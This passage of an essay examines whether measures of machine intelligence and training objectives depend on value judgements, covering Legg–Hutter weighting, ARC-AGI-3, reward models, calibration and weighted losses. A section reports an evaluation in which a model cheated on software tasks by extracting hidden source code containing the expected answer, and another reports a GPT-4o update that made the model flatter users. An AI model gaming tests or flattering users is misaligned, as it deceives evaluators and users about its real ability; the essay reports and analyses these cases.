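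But these ways of stopping the regress differ on what counts as an error. If Varela is right, a bacterium that swims towards a chemical it can't use has made a mistake by its own standard. MacDermott and colleagues' formula would show only that the goal of reaching that chemical predicts the bacterium's behaviour well. A thermostat that is stuck on has gone wrong only by the standard its owner had in mind.

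## Whether a measure can avoid choosing which tasks count

Anyone who ranks AI systems by a single score has to combine their results on different tasks, even if every system has goals of its own. This requires a weighting, a choice of how much each task or environment counts. The weighting can change the ranking, just as which of two students comes first in an exam can depend on how many marks each question carries, even when the markers agree about every answer.

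### Counting every task equally

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, implies that a measure can't rank anything if it tries to be neutral by counting every possible task equally. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) states the theorem this way: all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite environments.

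Suppose that a program has seen the bits 1, 1, 1 and has to predict the next two, one at a time. One rule always predicts 1. Another always predicts the opposite of the last bit. The table gives the number of correct predictions for each possible continuation:

| Continuation | Always 1 | Opposite of the last bit |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 1 | 2 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

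Every program, however clever its rule, is right half the time, because the next bit is 1 in half of the remaining continuations and 0 in the other half.

If 11 counts for half of the total and the other three continuations count for a sixth each, always predicting 1 gives 1.33 correct predictions on average, and the other rule gives 0.67. If 01 counts for half instead, the other rule does better, with 1.33 against 1.

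Most people would bet on 11, because patterns in our world often continue. Chollet takes the theorem to mean that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions about it. He also points out that an equal weighting doesn't describe the tasks that matter in our universe, whose laws of physics make it a specialised environment. A learner suited to our universe can therefore do much better than chance. But a measure that gives this learner a higher score has to count some problems more than others.

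### How the weighting decides the ranking

Suppose that agent A scores 0.9 in one environment and 0.2 in another, while agent B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Their totals depend on the weights:

| Weights | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1/8 and 1/4 | 0.1625 | 0.25 |

Each agent behaves the same way in both rows. A leads whenever the first environment counts for more than 1.2 times as much as the second. In the Legg–Hutter measure, the weights in the top row would mean that the shortest programs for the two environments are 2 and 3 bits long. On another reference machine, those lengths could be swapped.

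One could try to avoid weights by ranking one agent above another only if the first does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, report near consensus among decision theorists on a similar rule, that people should reject an option that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

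Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the rule is useless for ranking agents across all computable environments. For any two agents that behave differently, one can define an environment that treats them alike until they first choose different actions, then gives the maximum reward forever for the first agent's choice and nothing for any other. The first agent does better in that environment, and the second does better in a similar one built to reward its choice. Even an agent that does nothing therefore does better than any given rival in some environment.

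Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, proposes comparing agents by an election in which each environment votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that, with a finite number of voters, any voting rule that respects unanimous preferences and compares two candidates only by how voters rank those two must have a dictator, a voter whose preferences always decide the result. Here the dictator would be a single environment. Alexander shows that no single environment is a good test, because for any agent one can write another that ignores everything it observes, repeats the first agent's actions and gets the same score in that environment.

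With infinitely many environments, a rule without a dictator exists. It amounts to a complete list of the sets of environments that count as winning majorities. If A wins in every even-numbered environment and B in every odd-numbered one, the list has to include one of these two sets. There are acceptable lists for either choice, so someone still has to choose. Mathematicians can prove that such a list exists, but no one can write one down, so Alexander's method can't settle a contest like this between two actual programs.

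### Choosing the reference machine

Legg and Hutter weight an environment by the length of its shortest program on a reference machine, so the choice of machine determines the weights. Hibbard shows that one can design a universal machine that runs any chosen environment, such as a game of noughts and crosses, from the one-bit program "1" and requires every other useful program to begin with a long row of zeros. The game then has a weight of a half. If the row has at least ten zeros, all other environments together weigh less than a thousandth, so an agent's "universal intelligence" is almost exactly half its score at noughts and crosses.

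Leike and Hutter go further, even though Hutter co-invented the measure. They construct priors, which are the probabilities an agent assigns to environments before it starts. One, the indifference prior, applies to an agent that optimizes over only a fixed number of steps. Its reference machine reads the first bits of each program as a key, with one bit for each step. The machine swaps the agent's action for its opposite if the bit is 1 and leaves it unchanged if the bit is 0.

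If there is only one step, an environment that rewards pressing the left button has two equally weighted versions, one that rewards left and one that rewards right, so neither button is a better choice. For longer lifetimes, the keys likewise turn any sequence of actions into every other sequence equally often. All agents therefore get the same score, as all predictors did in the bit-string example.

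Another construction is the dogmatic prior. It puts a large weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a certain policy, but gives no reward ever again after the agent first departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.91 to hell following a departure, and expects a reward of 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, if it follows the policy. Departing has an expected reward of at most 0.09, because there is only a 0.09 chance of avoiding hell and the maximum reward is 1. The agent therefore follows the policy, and it never learns whether departing would lead to hell, because its observations are the same either way. With such a prior, an agent could keep predicting only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which is worse than guessing at random.

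These constructions undermine the claim that AIXI, the theoretical agent at the top of Legg and Hutter's ranking, is the most intelligent agent possible. AIXI gets its prior from a reference machine, and it ranks highest only if the tester uses the same machine. If AIXI has a suitable dogmatic prior and the tester uses an ordinary machine, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

A tester can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose the measure's weights so that AIXI scores badly. Suppose that 99 per cent of the weight goes to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action brings the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Leike and Hutter also prove that for every computable policy, including doing nothing, some reference machine makes its score arbitrarily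 close to the maximum. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

Pure prediction is much less sensitive to the choice of machine. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised an ideal method of prediction that gives more weight to shorter explanations. When it predicts a computable sequence of bits, the number of errors is at most proportional to the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence. Changing the machine changes this length by no more than a constant, the length of a program that translates between the machines. If the change allows 300 more errors, those errors are 0.03 per cent of a million predictions and a smaller share of any longer sequence.

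The difference arises because a predictor receives the next bit whether or not its prediction was correct, while an agent receives only the results of the actions it takes. If an agent's prior leads it not to explore, it may never get the evidence that would correct the prior.

This only partly helps a definition based on prediction. An allowance of 300 errors guarantees nothing in a test of 300 predictions, and anyone comparing two actual forecasting programs still has to choose which sequences they should predict.

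### Natural machines and smaller classes

A defender of the Legg–Hutter measure can reply that nobody would use such contrived machines. Leike and Hutter agree that theirs are unnatural. For instance, every program on the machine behind the indifference prior is longer than the agent's lifetime. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a weighting of machines that nobody had chosen, using the idea that some machines are easier to simulate than others. He considered a process that moves at random from machine to machine, with shorter translation programs making a move more likely. If the share of time at each machine settled down in the long run, those shares would be the weighting. Müller found that no such stable shares exist. One could instead accept only machines with short translations to and from a standard machine, but someone would have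 to choose the standard.

Another reply is to restrict the environments. Leike and Hutter mention a class in which the current state contains all the relevant information and an agent can always return to any state. In these environments, an ideal agent's expected reward approaches the best possible as the agent looks further ahead, whatever its prior. But nothing in them is irreversible, so a test confined to them would leave out tasks where a mistake can be permanent, such as crossing a busy road.

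Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves a guarantee for Thompson sampling in a broader class of environments. A Thompson sampling agent picks a hypothesis about its environment at random, favouring likelier ones, acts on it for a while and then picks again. In the long run, its expected reward approaches the best possible. This standard is objective, but two agents that meet it may take very different amounts of time, and it doesn't rank them. Leike and Hutter also showed that an agent can satisfy a similar guarantee by falling into a trap, where it easily does as well as possible because hardly any reward is available.

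Hibbard's own remedy is to restrict the measure to a finite set of environments, those whose number of states lies between two limits. He cites an estimate that the universe contains at most 10^90 bits of information, so the universe might be a machine with a finite number of states. Because the measure covers finitely many environments, their weights no longer have to shrink towards zero as they become more complex. Hibbard thinks complex environments may even deserve more weight. He argues that Occam's razor favours short answers, but the programs in an intelligence test are the questions, and longer questions are harder.

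The no-free-lunch problem arises again if environments of the same size count equally and never return to an earlier state. Hibbard thinks the universe meets the second condition because of the second law of thermodynamics. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is an otherwise identical one that gives 0. An agent can be in that state only once and behaves the same way in both environments until then, so it can't tell which one it is in. Over all such pairs, every agent gets the average reward.

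Hibbard therefore proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language that handles numbers. Similar actions will then usually have similar results, so an agent can learn from past cases. He acknowledges that this skews the test towards the physical world. In his view, our definition of intelligence ultimately depends on intuitions we develop by using our minds in that world.

Dominitz and Manski object to the preference for simplicity. They know of no serious basis for believing that simpler environments are more likely than complex ones, and they think people differ enormously about what "simple" means. Machine-learning researchers have practical reasons to prefer simple hypotheses, such as saving computation, but these reasons don't show that the world is simple. Legg and Hutter could answer that any measure needs some preference among environments. Hibbard notes that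 when there are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite, all but a tiny part of the score has to come from a finite number of them. Simplicity is one way to select these environments, but Dominitz and Manski object that nobody has shown it to be the right way.

### Whether an arbitrary weighting is a human value

Leike and Hutter call the measure "subjective", by which they mean that the score depends on which machine someone chooses. A person can choose a machine without making a value judgment. For example, two testers could toss a coin to decide between the two sets of weights for agents A and B, and the weights would be values only in the numerical sense.

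Other measurements also involve arbitrary choices, such as putting zero longitude at Greenwich. Moving it to Paris would not change the distance between any two cities, whereas changing the weights can reverse the order of two agents. The coin toss keeps human values out, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept the ranking.

A tester might justify a choice of tasks by how common each one is. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, suggest that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that the chance of meeting a challenge in the test would match the chance of meeting it in life. The tester would first have to choose whose life to count, since a fisherman and a bat meet different challenges in the same bay. Once that is settled, how often a challenge comes up is a fact. Weighting tasks by importance instead, as a hospital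 would if it counted diagnosis for more than chess, would be a human value judgement in the full sense.

So a measure can be value-free once its weights are set. But there are infinitely many such measures, and they rank agents' intelligence differently. Anderson's followers, who think people's interests determine what a thick concept covers, would expect people to choose a measure based on what they care about. The theorems don't show that everyone must choose this way. Someone who chooses a reference machine for its simplicity relies on an epistemic value at most.

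### Two tests from 2011

Because nobody can calculate the Legg–Hutter measure exactly, Legg and Veness built an approximation. They used the programming language BF, which has eight symbols, and added an instruction that writes a random symbol. They created each environment by choosing symbols at random until they had a complete program. This method is less likely to produce long programs, so simple environments automatically count for more.

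Each program took in the agent's actions and returned an observation and a reward between −100 and +100. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to produce a turn, since no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. They ran each remaining program twice, once with the signs of the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

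They tested six kinds of agent, with 10,000 samples per test for all but the slowest. In runs of 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as expected. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, one that tracked the average reward for each action, three versions of Q-learning (a method that learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation), and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI. MC-AIXI did not rank first in shorter runs, apparently because it learns slowly, so the ranking also depends on the run length the tester chooses.

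Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the machine's tape and swapped the order of observation and reward, and the results stayed much the same. This suggests that a reference machine need not behave like those in Leike and Hutter's proofs. But they tried only one reference machine, and they acknowledge that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists. They also judged the test partly by whether it agreed with their own ranking of the agents.

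Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people and a program the same test in *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011). The player moves between coloured cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, move in repeating patterns and leave positive and negative rewards in the cells they visit. Both appear as neutral symbols, so the player has to work out which is which. The test used seven environments, each with three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves, so that a person could finish in about 20 minutes.

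Twenty PhD students and staff from a university department took the test. The researchers compared them with a Q-learning program, after trying 400 combinations of settings to find one that suited it. On a scale from −1 to 1, where random play averages 0, the program scored 0.259 and the people 0.237. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns, and this relation was stronger for the program.

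Insa-Cabrera and co-authors didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test had failed to measure the real difference between it and their colleagues. They mentioned the small sample and the tuning, but suspected that the main problem was the choice of environments, which made simple patterns very likely and rich interaction impossible. They wanted to give more weight to building up knowledge and dealing with others. Legg and Veness thought that the random structure of the environments suited algorithms, and that the test differed significantly from the measure it was meant to approximate.

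Rejecting a test because people did no better on it than a simple program may look like cheating, but it has a precedent in thermometers. The makers of early thermometers had to check them against the feeling of hot and cold, and people later came to trust the thermometer over the feeling. That was reasonable partly because different thermometers roughly agreed with one another. Legg and Veness had only one reference machine, so they couldn't check whether tests of intelligence agreed in a similar way.

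### Chollet's case for a human frame of reference

Chollet thinks a single scale for all intelligence is a mistake. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can do well at many sports but couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. He argues that human intelligence is general in the same limited way. People are good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than the simple method of always going to the farthest remaining point. They handle spatial puzzles well in two dimensions, less well in three and hardly at all in four.

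Chollet holds that any intelligence has a scope, the range of tasks to which it applies. He argues that the value of one scope over another is entirely subjective, and that we wouldn't perceive a system as intelligent if its scope had nothing in common with ours. He concludes that a human frame of reference is both legitimate and necessary.

The argument gives good reason to think that a tester needs a scope, but it doesn't show that the scope must be human. A biologist could measure how efficiently various animals and robots learn the tasks that an octopus faces. Chollet prefers human tasks partly for a practical reason, since he says that they are the only range of tasks we can meaningfully assess "at this time". He also accepts that intelligence very different from ours could exist and have value. His conclusion is therefore better as advice about what to measure now than as a limit on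 what intelligence can be.

### Two human standards for general intelligence

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, applies this advice. It defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark of the same name consists of simple video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions and have to discover how to win.

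The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They relied on ideas such as solid objects, gravity and the difference between inside and outside, and they tested every game on people before accepting it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes all versions of ARC as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Selecting tasks this way is also a choice of weights. Multiplying ten-digit numbers, for example, gets no weight because it is hard for people and easy for computers.

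The scoring compares how many actions the agent takes with how many people take when they first play. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels count for more, and the penalty for taking more actions than people did is quadratic. An agent that takes twice as many therefore gets a quarter of the credit for the level. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so calculation does not lower the score. The foundation considered measures such as time, computing power and risk, and calls its decision to reduce them all to a number of actions "opinionated".

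ARC-AGI-3 is also meant to test whether an agent can set goals, which the foundation describes as identifying interesting or desirable states without instructions. But the designers have decided which state counts as winning. An agent that chose instead to arrange the coloured cells in an attractive pattern would score nothing, however skilfully it did so.

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that comparisons with human efficiency are useful evidence about behaviour but shouldn't define good reasoning. A person and a machine may finish a game in the same number of moves without understanding it in the same way.

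*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, proposes a broader human standard. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its test draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human mental abilities that builds partly on Carroll's three levels. The test covers ten areas, such as mathematics, reading and writing, hearing, and speed, and each counts for 10 per cent of the score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60 per cent.

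Even equal shares depend on where one draws the lines between areas. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing long-term memories and retrieving them as separate areas, so the two together count for twice as much as mathematics. Merging them would make each area count for about 11 per cent. Under the existing division, a system that couldn't store any new memories but was perfect in the other nine areas would score 90 per cent, although its users would have to explain their work to it again every day. A deaf mathematician would lose points because she can't hear, though few people would regard that as a gap in her intelligence.

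### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

Testers who agree on the tasks can still disagree about what counts as completing one. In June 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person would need.

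The model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
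|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so those tasks had a weight of zero in this estimate.

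The three estimates score the same behavior differently. Copying the hidden answer was an efficient way to get a passing mark, and the model would have received full credit in a Legg–Hutter environment that rewarded passing marks. But it failed if the goal was to write a working program within the rules. METR wanted to judge, among other things, whether the model could automate AI research, and a copied answer is poor evidence of that. Someone measuring the model's skill at finding security holes might reasonably count the same attempt as a success.

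## Where human judgement enters a training objective

Before METR could score GPT-5.6 Sol, it had to decide whether a copied answer counted as a success. Developers face this kind of decision earlier, because they can't train a model until something scores its outputs. During pretraining, a current language model is scored on how well it predicts text. During post-training, it answers questions and attempts tasks, and people, other models or automatic checks score the results. According to the argument from training, someone always chose how to rank the outputs, and that choice was a value judgement. But people have to judge much more at some stages than at others.

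### Predicting the next word

In pretraining, the model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which can be shorter than words.) The loss depends on p, the probability the model gave to the word the writer actually used. The usual loss, the log loss, is −log₂ p, which is Friston's surprise measured in bits. It is 1 bit if p is 0.5, 2 bits if p is 0.25, and about 6.6 bits if p is 0.01.

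The log loss rewards honest probabilities. Suppose that after "salt and", three-quarters of writers put "pepper" and the rest put "vinegar". The model's average loss depends on how it divides the probability between the two words:

| Probability given to "pepper" | Average loss in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 0.99 | 1.67 |

The model's average loss is lowest when it predicts the true frequency, 0.75. A higher prediction reduces the loss a little each time "pepper" comes up but increases it much more each time "vinegar" does. Statisticians call a loss "strictly proper" when predicting the true probabilities always gives the lowest average loss.

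Strictly proper losses all have the same best prediction but can rank other predictions differently. Suppose that one patient in ten has a certain disease. One model assigns every patient a probability of 0, and another assigns 0.3. The first model has the better Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, at 0.10 against 0.13. But its log loss is infinite, because it gave zero probability to something that happened, while the second model's is about 0.64 bits. Whoever chooses between these losses is deciding how bad it is to be certain and wrong. This is a judgement about what makes a belief good, so it reflects an epistemic value at most.

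A low log loss is also different from telling the truth. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) point out that a model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, but would predict text very badly. They prove that a model that fits its training text well should still make certain errors, even if everything in the text is true. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after pretraining.

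When a model is trained to predict text, nobody ranks its individual outputs. A cook who wrote "vinegar" in a recipe was telling readers what to buy, and had no opinion about what a language model should say. Writers' values do affect the text that the model learns to predict, but the training objective rewards accurate prediction equally, whether the text is a racist pamphlet or a nursing manual.

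A defender of the argument from training can reply that the value judgement lies in choosing human text. Developers could train a similar network on birdsong, but they choose writing because they want a machine useful to people. That choice is a judgement about what is worth building, like the greyhound breeder's preference for speed, and it needn't enter the definition of what the machine can do.

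Developers also choose which texts to train on, and this affects the objective more directly. In 2024, researchers at the company Hugging Face had a language model rate web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, and built a training set from those that scored at least 3. In 2025, Anthropic described experiments in which it removed information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. The first choice reflects a view of what is worth learning, and the second a view of what is dangerous. Both give some pages a weight of zero in the objective. Selecting pages therefore involves value judgements, but the writer's words determine the targets for each selected page.

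### Learning from people's preferences

A model that has only learned to predict text may answer a question with a list of similar questions, because such lists are common online. Developers therefore train it further on judgements about which answers are better. In the usual method, people choose the better of two answers to the same request. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

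Reward models usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If the rewards differ by 1, the answer with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance, and if they differ by 2, it has an 88 per cent chance.

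Only the difference between the two answers' rewards matters, so rewards of 101 and 100 predict the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0. The reward model therefore can't learn from comparisons alone whether either answer is good, since one is preferred even when both contain dangerous advice.

The gap also measures how far people agree, which may have little to do with how much they care. If 99 out of 100 people prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the gap is about 4.6. If only 60 out of 100 prefer the safer of two pieces of medical advice, the gap is about 0.4. The language model would then gain more than ten times as much reward from correcting the spelling as from giving the safer advice, although hardly anyone thinks that spelling matters more.

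The fourth premise of the argument from training, that choosing a ranking is a value judgement, is most plausible here. The people who compare the answers judge which is better, using the developer's instructions on what to look for. Some of their judgements are purely epistemic, such as preferring a correct sum to an incorrect one, while others concern tact, fairness or harm.

A model can also compare the answers, using principles that people have written. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind in 2022. When it published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it explained that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. No person needs to look at each pair of answers, but Claude is applying principles that people wrote, and those principles are openly about what is good.

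Developers must also decide how much each source of reward should count. In May 2025 OpenAI explained that it combines several, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. An update to GPT-4o that April had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Users had rated particular answers but had not decided how much their approval should count compared with accuracy.

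### Learning from answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can supply the score. In its January 2025 report on the R1 model, the Chinese company DeepSeek described rewarding mathematical answers that matched the known solution and code that passed a set of tests. It avoided reward models for these tasks because a language model can learn to exploit a reward model's mistakes. For open-ended requests, which had no such check, it still used reward models that predict human preferences.

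A proof checker doesn't even need to be given the solution. It accepts a proof if every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. Mathematicians who disagree about whether a theorem is beautiful or useful will get the same result when they run the checker on its proof.

People still have to decide what is worth proving, because the checker would accept endless proofs of sums such as 17 + 26 = 43. Someone also decided that a valid proof should earn a reward of 1 and anything else 0. As a result, a ten-line proof that shows why a theorem is true gets the same reward as a 4,000-line proof that nobody can follow, although most mathematicians would prefer the short one.

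The programmer's choices matter even more when she uses a set of tests. Suppose she checks a sorting program on ten lists. A program that has stored the ten sorted lists will pass, even though it can't sort any others. She has to judge whether ten tests are enough, because nothing determines that in the way logic determines whether a proof is valid.

A score of right or wrong also leaves out whether the model knew that it might be wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses such scores. If a model has a 30 per cent chance of being right, guessing earns it 0.3 on average, whether it presents the guess as certain or as doubtful. The proposed remedy makes the model state its confidence and subtracts a Brier score from its reward:

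reward = 1 if correct, otherwise 0 − (stated confidence − 1 if correct, otherwise 0)²

A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right now receives an average reward of 0.09 if it states a confidence of 0.3, but −0.27 if it states 0.9. In the experiments, ordinary training made stated confidence less reliable, while training with the added term made it more reliable and also improved accuracy. The same check on the answers can therefore be used in different training objectives, and a person has to decide whether to reward the model for expressing doubt honestly.

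### The price of an error

Counting every mistake equally is also a decision about how bad mistakes are. Suppose that a radiologist thinks missing a case of pneumonia is five times as bad as a false alarm, and that a model gives a patient a probability p of having pneumonia. Raising the alarm is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected harm, measured in false alarms, is 1 − p. Not raising it is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected harm is 5p. The two are equal when p = 1/6, so raising the alarm is the better choice whenever p is higher than that.

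The radiologist should therefore raise the alarm whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 1/6. Among 600 patients exactly at this threshold, about 100 have pneumonia. If she raises the alarm for all 600, there will be about 500 false alarms with a penalty of 1 each, for a total of 500. If she raises it for none, she will miss about 100 cases with a penalty of 5 each, which is also 500.

If missing a disease is c times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for diagnosing it is a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + c). When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1/2. A doctor who always chooses the likelier diagnosis is therefore acting as if they were equally bad, perhaps without having thought about it. Doctors can study how many patients die after a missed diagnosis and how many healthy people have unnecessary treatment, but medical evidence can't settle how many unnecessary treatments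 are as bad as one death.

The same arithmetic applies when a language model can either answer a question or decline to. Kalai and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The second guesses and gets ten of them right, so it scores 70 and the first scores 60. If the benchmark deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second would score 40 and the first would still score 60.

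If a wrong answer costs k points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is more than k ÷ (1 + k):

| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/4 |
| 9 | 9/10 |

Someone trying to remember the name of a film may be happy with a penalty of 0, because a wrong guess does no harm, but a nurse checking a dose might want one well above 9.

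Kalai and colleagues think models keep making things up partly because developers optimise them for tests that reward guessing. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates, all wrong. This shows the model guesses even when the instructions discourage it, but not that the tests are the reason. The experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards* are better evidence, because they changed the reward and the model's stated confidence became more reliable.

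### Putting the price into the loss

A developer who knows how bad each error is can make pneumonia images count for more in the loss, or she can train with an ordinary loss and adjust the predictions afterwards. Many developers choose the first method, assuming that a model learns best when it trains on the objective people care about. In *Misaligned by Design*, the economist David Autor and three colleagues compared the two methods on chest X-rays and everyday photographs and found that the first did worse.

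They explain the failure by distinguishing two things that a loss gives a model an incentive to do. The model has to learn how likely pneumonia is in each patient, and it has to choose an output in the light of what it has learned. Suppose that the loss counts pneumonia 99 times as heavily as other diagnoses. If the real probability is q, the output that brings the lowest loss is 99q ÷ (99q + 1 − q):

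| Real probability of pneumonia | Best output under the weighted loss |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.99 |

These outputs are right for making decisions, because they exceed 1/2 when the real probability exceeds 1/100, the correct threshold if a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. But training now rewards the model less for distinguishing a patient with a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia from one with a 50 per cent chance, because its output will be high for both.

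Suppose that half of the patients have a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia and half have a 50 per cent chance. A model that can't distinguish the two groups has to give everyone a 30 per cent chance. Learning to distinguish them could reduce its loss by about 17 per cent under the ordinary log loss, but by only about 11 per cent under the weighted one. In the extreme case where only pneumonia images count, the model can get a perfect score by always reporting pneumonia, so it has nothing to learn. At extreme probabilities, however, the weights can strengthen the incentive to learn.

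For the main test, Autor and colleagues used 91,324 chest X-rays from a collection of 112,120, keeping those that had a single label, either a disease or "no finding". They repeated the training five times. They also trained a different network on photographs of animals, plants and objects, emphasising the class that was hardest to recognise. In each case, they gave one class 99 times the weight of any other and judged both methods by the weighted loss. The last column below shows the change in a second measure, which counts correct classifications and gives more credit for the emphasised class:

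| Emphasised class | Loss with weights in training | Loss with weights applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Improvement in classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
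| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Applying the weights afterwards gave a lower loss in every case, even though the other method used this loss in training. The practical benefit was smaller, because better probabilities often lead to the same diagnosis. The improvement for pneumonia is also rather uncertain. Only 0.3 per cent of the training images showed pneumonia, and if the share was similar in the test images, they included only about 55 cases.

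The result doesn't mean that developers should ignore how bad each error is. A model trained without weights and not adjusted afterwards did worse than one trained with weights. The result may depend on the problem. In earlier work, three of the four researchers had trained models only to decide whether a patient had pneumonia, and found a much smaller effect.

### Whether the judgement can wait until after training

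If Autor and colleagues are right, a developer can sometimes do better by keeping judgements about harm out of the objective. Two hospitals could then use the same network even if one considers a missed case five times as bad as a false alarm and the other considers it 50 times as bad. Each hospital would apply its own threshold to the same probabilities.

Philosophers have had a similar argument about science. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements, because they must decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept a hypothesis, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses at all, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do.

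Jeffrey's reply doesn't cover every use of a model, because researchers also draw conclusions from the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the example of a competition to predict how people's lives would turn out, in which even the best predictions were poor. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may miss a chance to make policy more effective. If they wrongly conclude the opposite, governments may waste money and harm people by relying on algorithms. Someone has to weigh these risks before announcing a conclusion.

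Some philosophers also doubt that training itself can be free of values. Many rules can fit the same data, so a developer has to build in some preference among them. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson argues that these internal design choices involve values, as do the data and the decisions that people make with the results.

In *Values in machine learning*, Sterkenburg (2025) thinks that some arguments of this kind are too quick, because developers can have purely epistemic reasons for preferring one rule to another. But he accepts the conclusion, since putting these reasons into practice inevitably brings in other values. For example, a developer might have good epistemic reasons to keep training a model but stop because electricity is expensive.

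The chest X-rays support Sterkenburg's position. The unweighted loss counts every image once. Infiltration appeared in 10.5 per cent of the training images and pneumonia in 0.3 per cent, so infiltration had about 35 times as much influence on the loss. If the images are typical of the patients a hospital sees, this weighting reflects how common each condition is, and nobody has to judge which is more serious. But a network can't learn to detect every condition equally well, and someone who cares most about pneumonia might prefer to give it more weight.

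### What researchers value in each other's work

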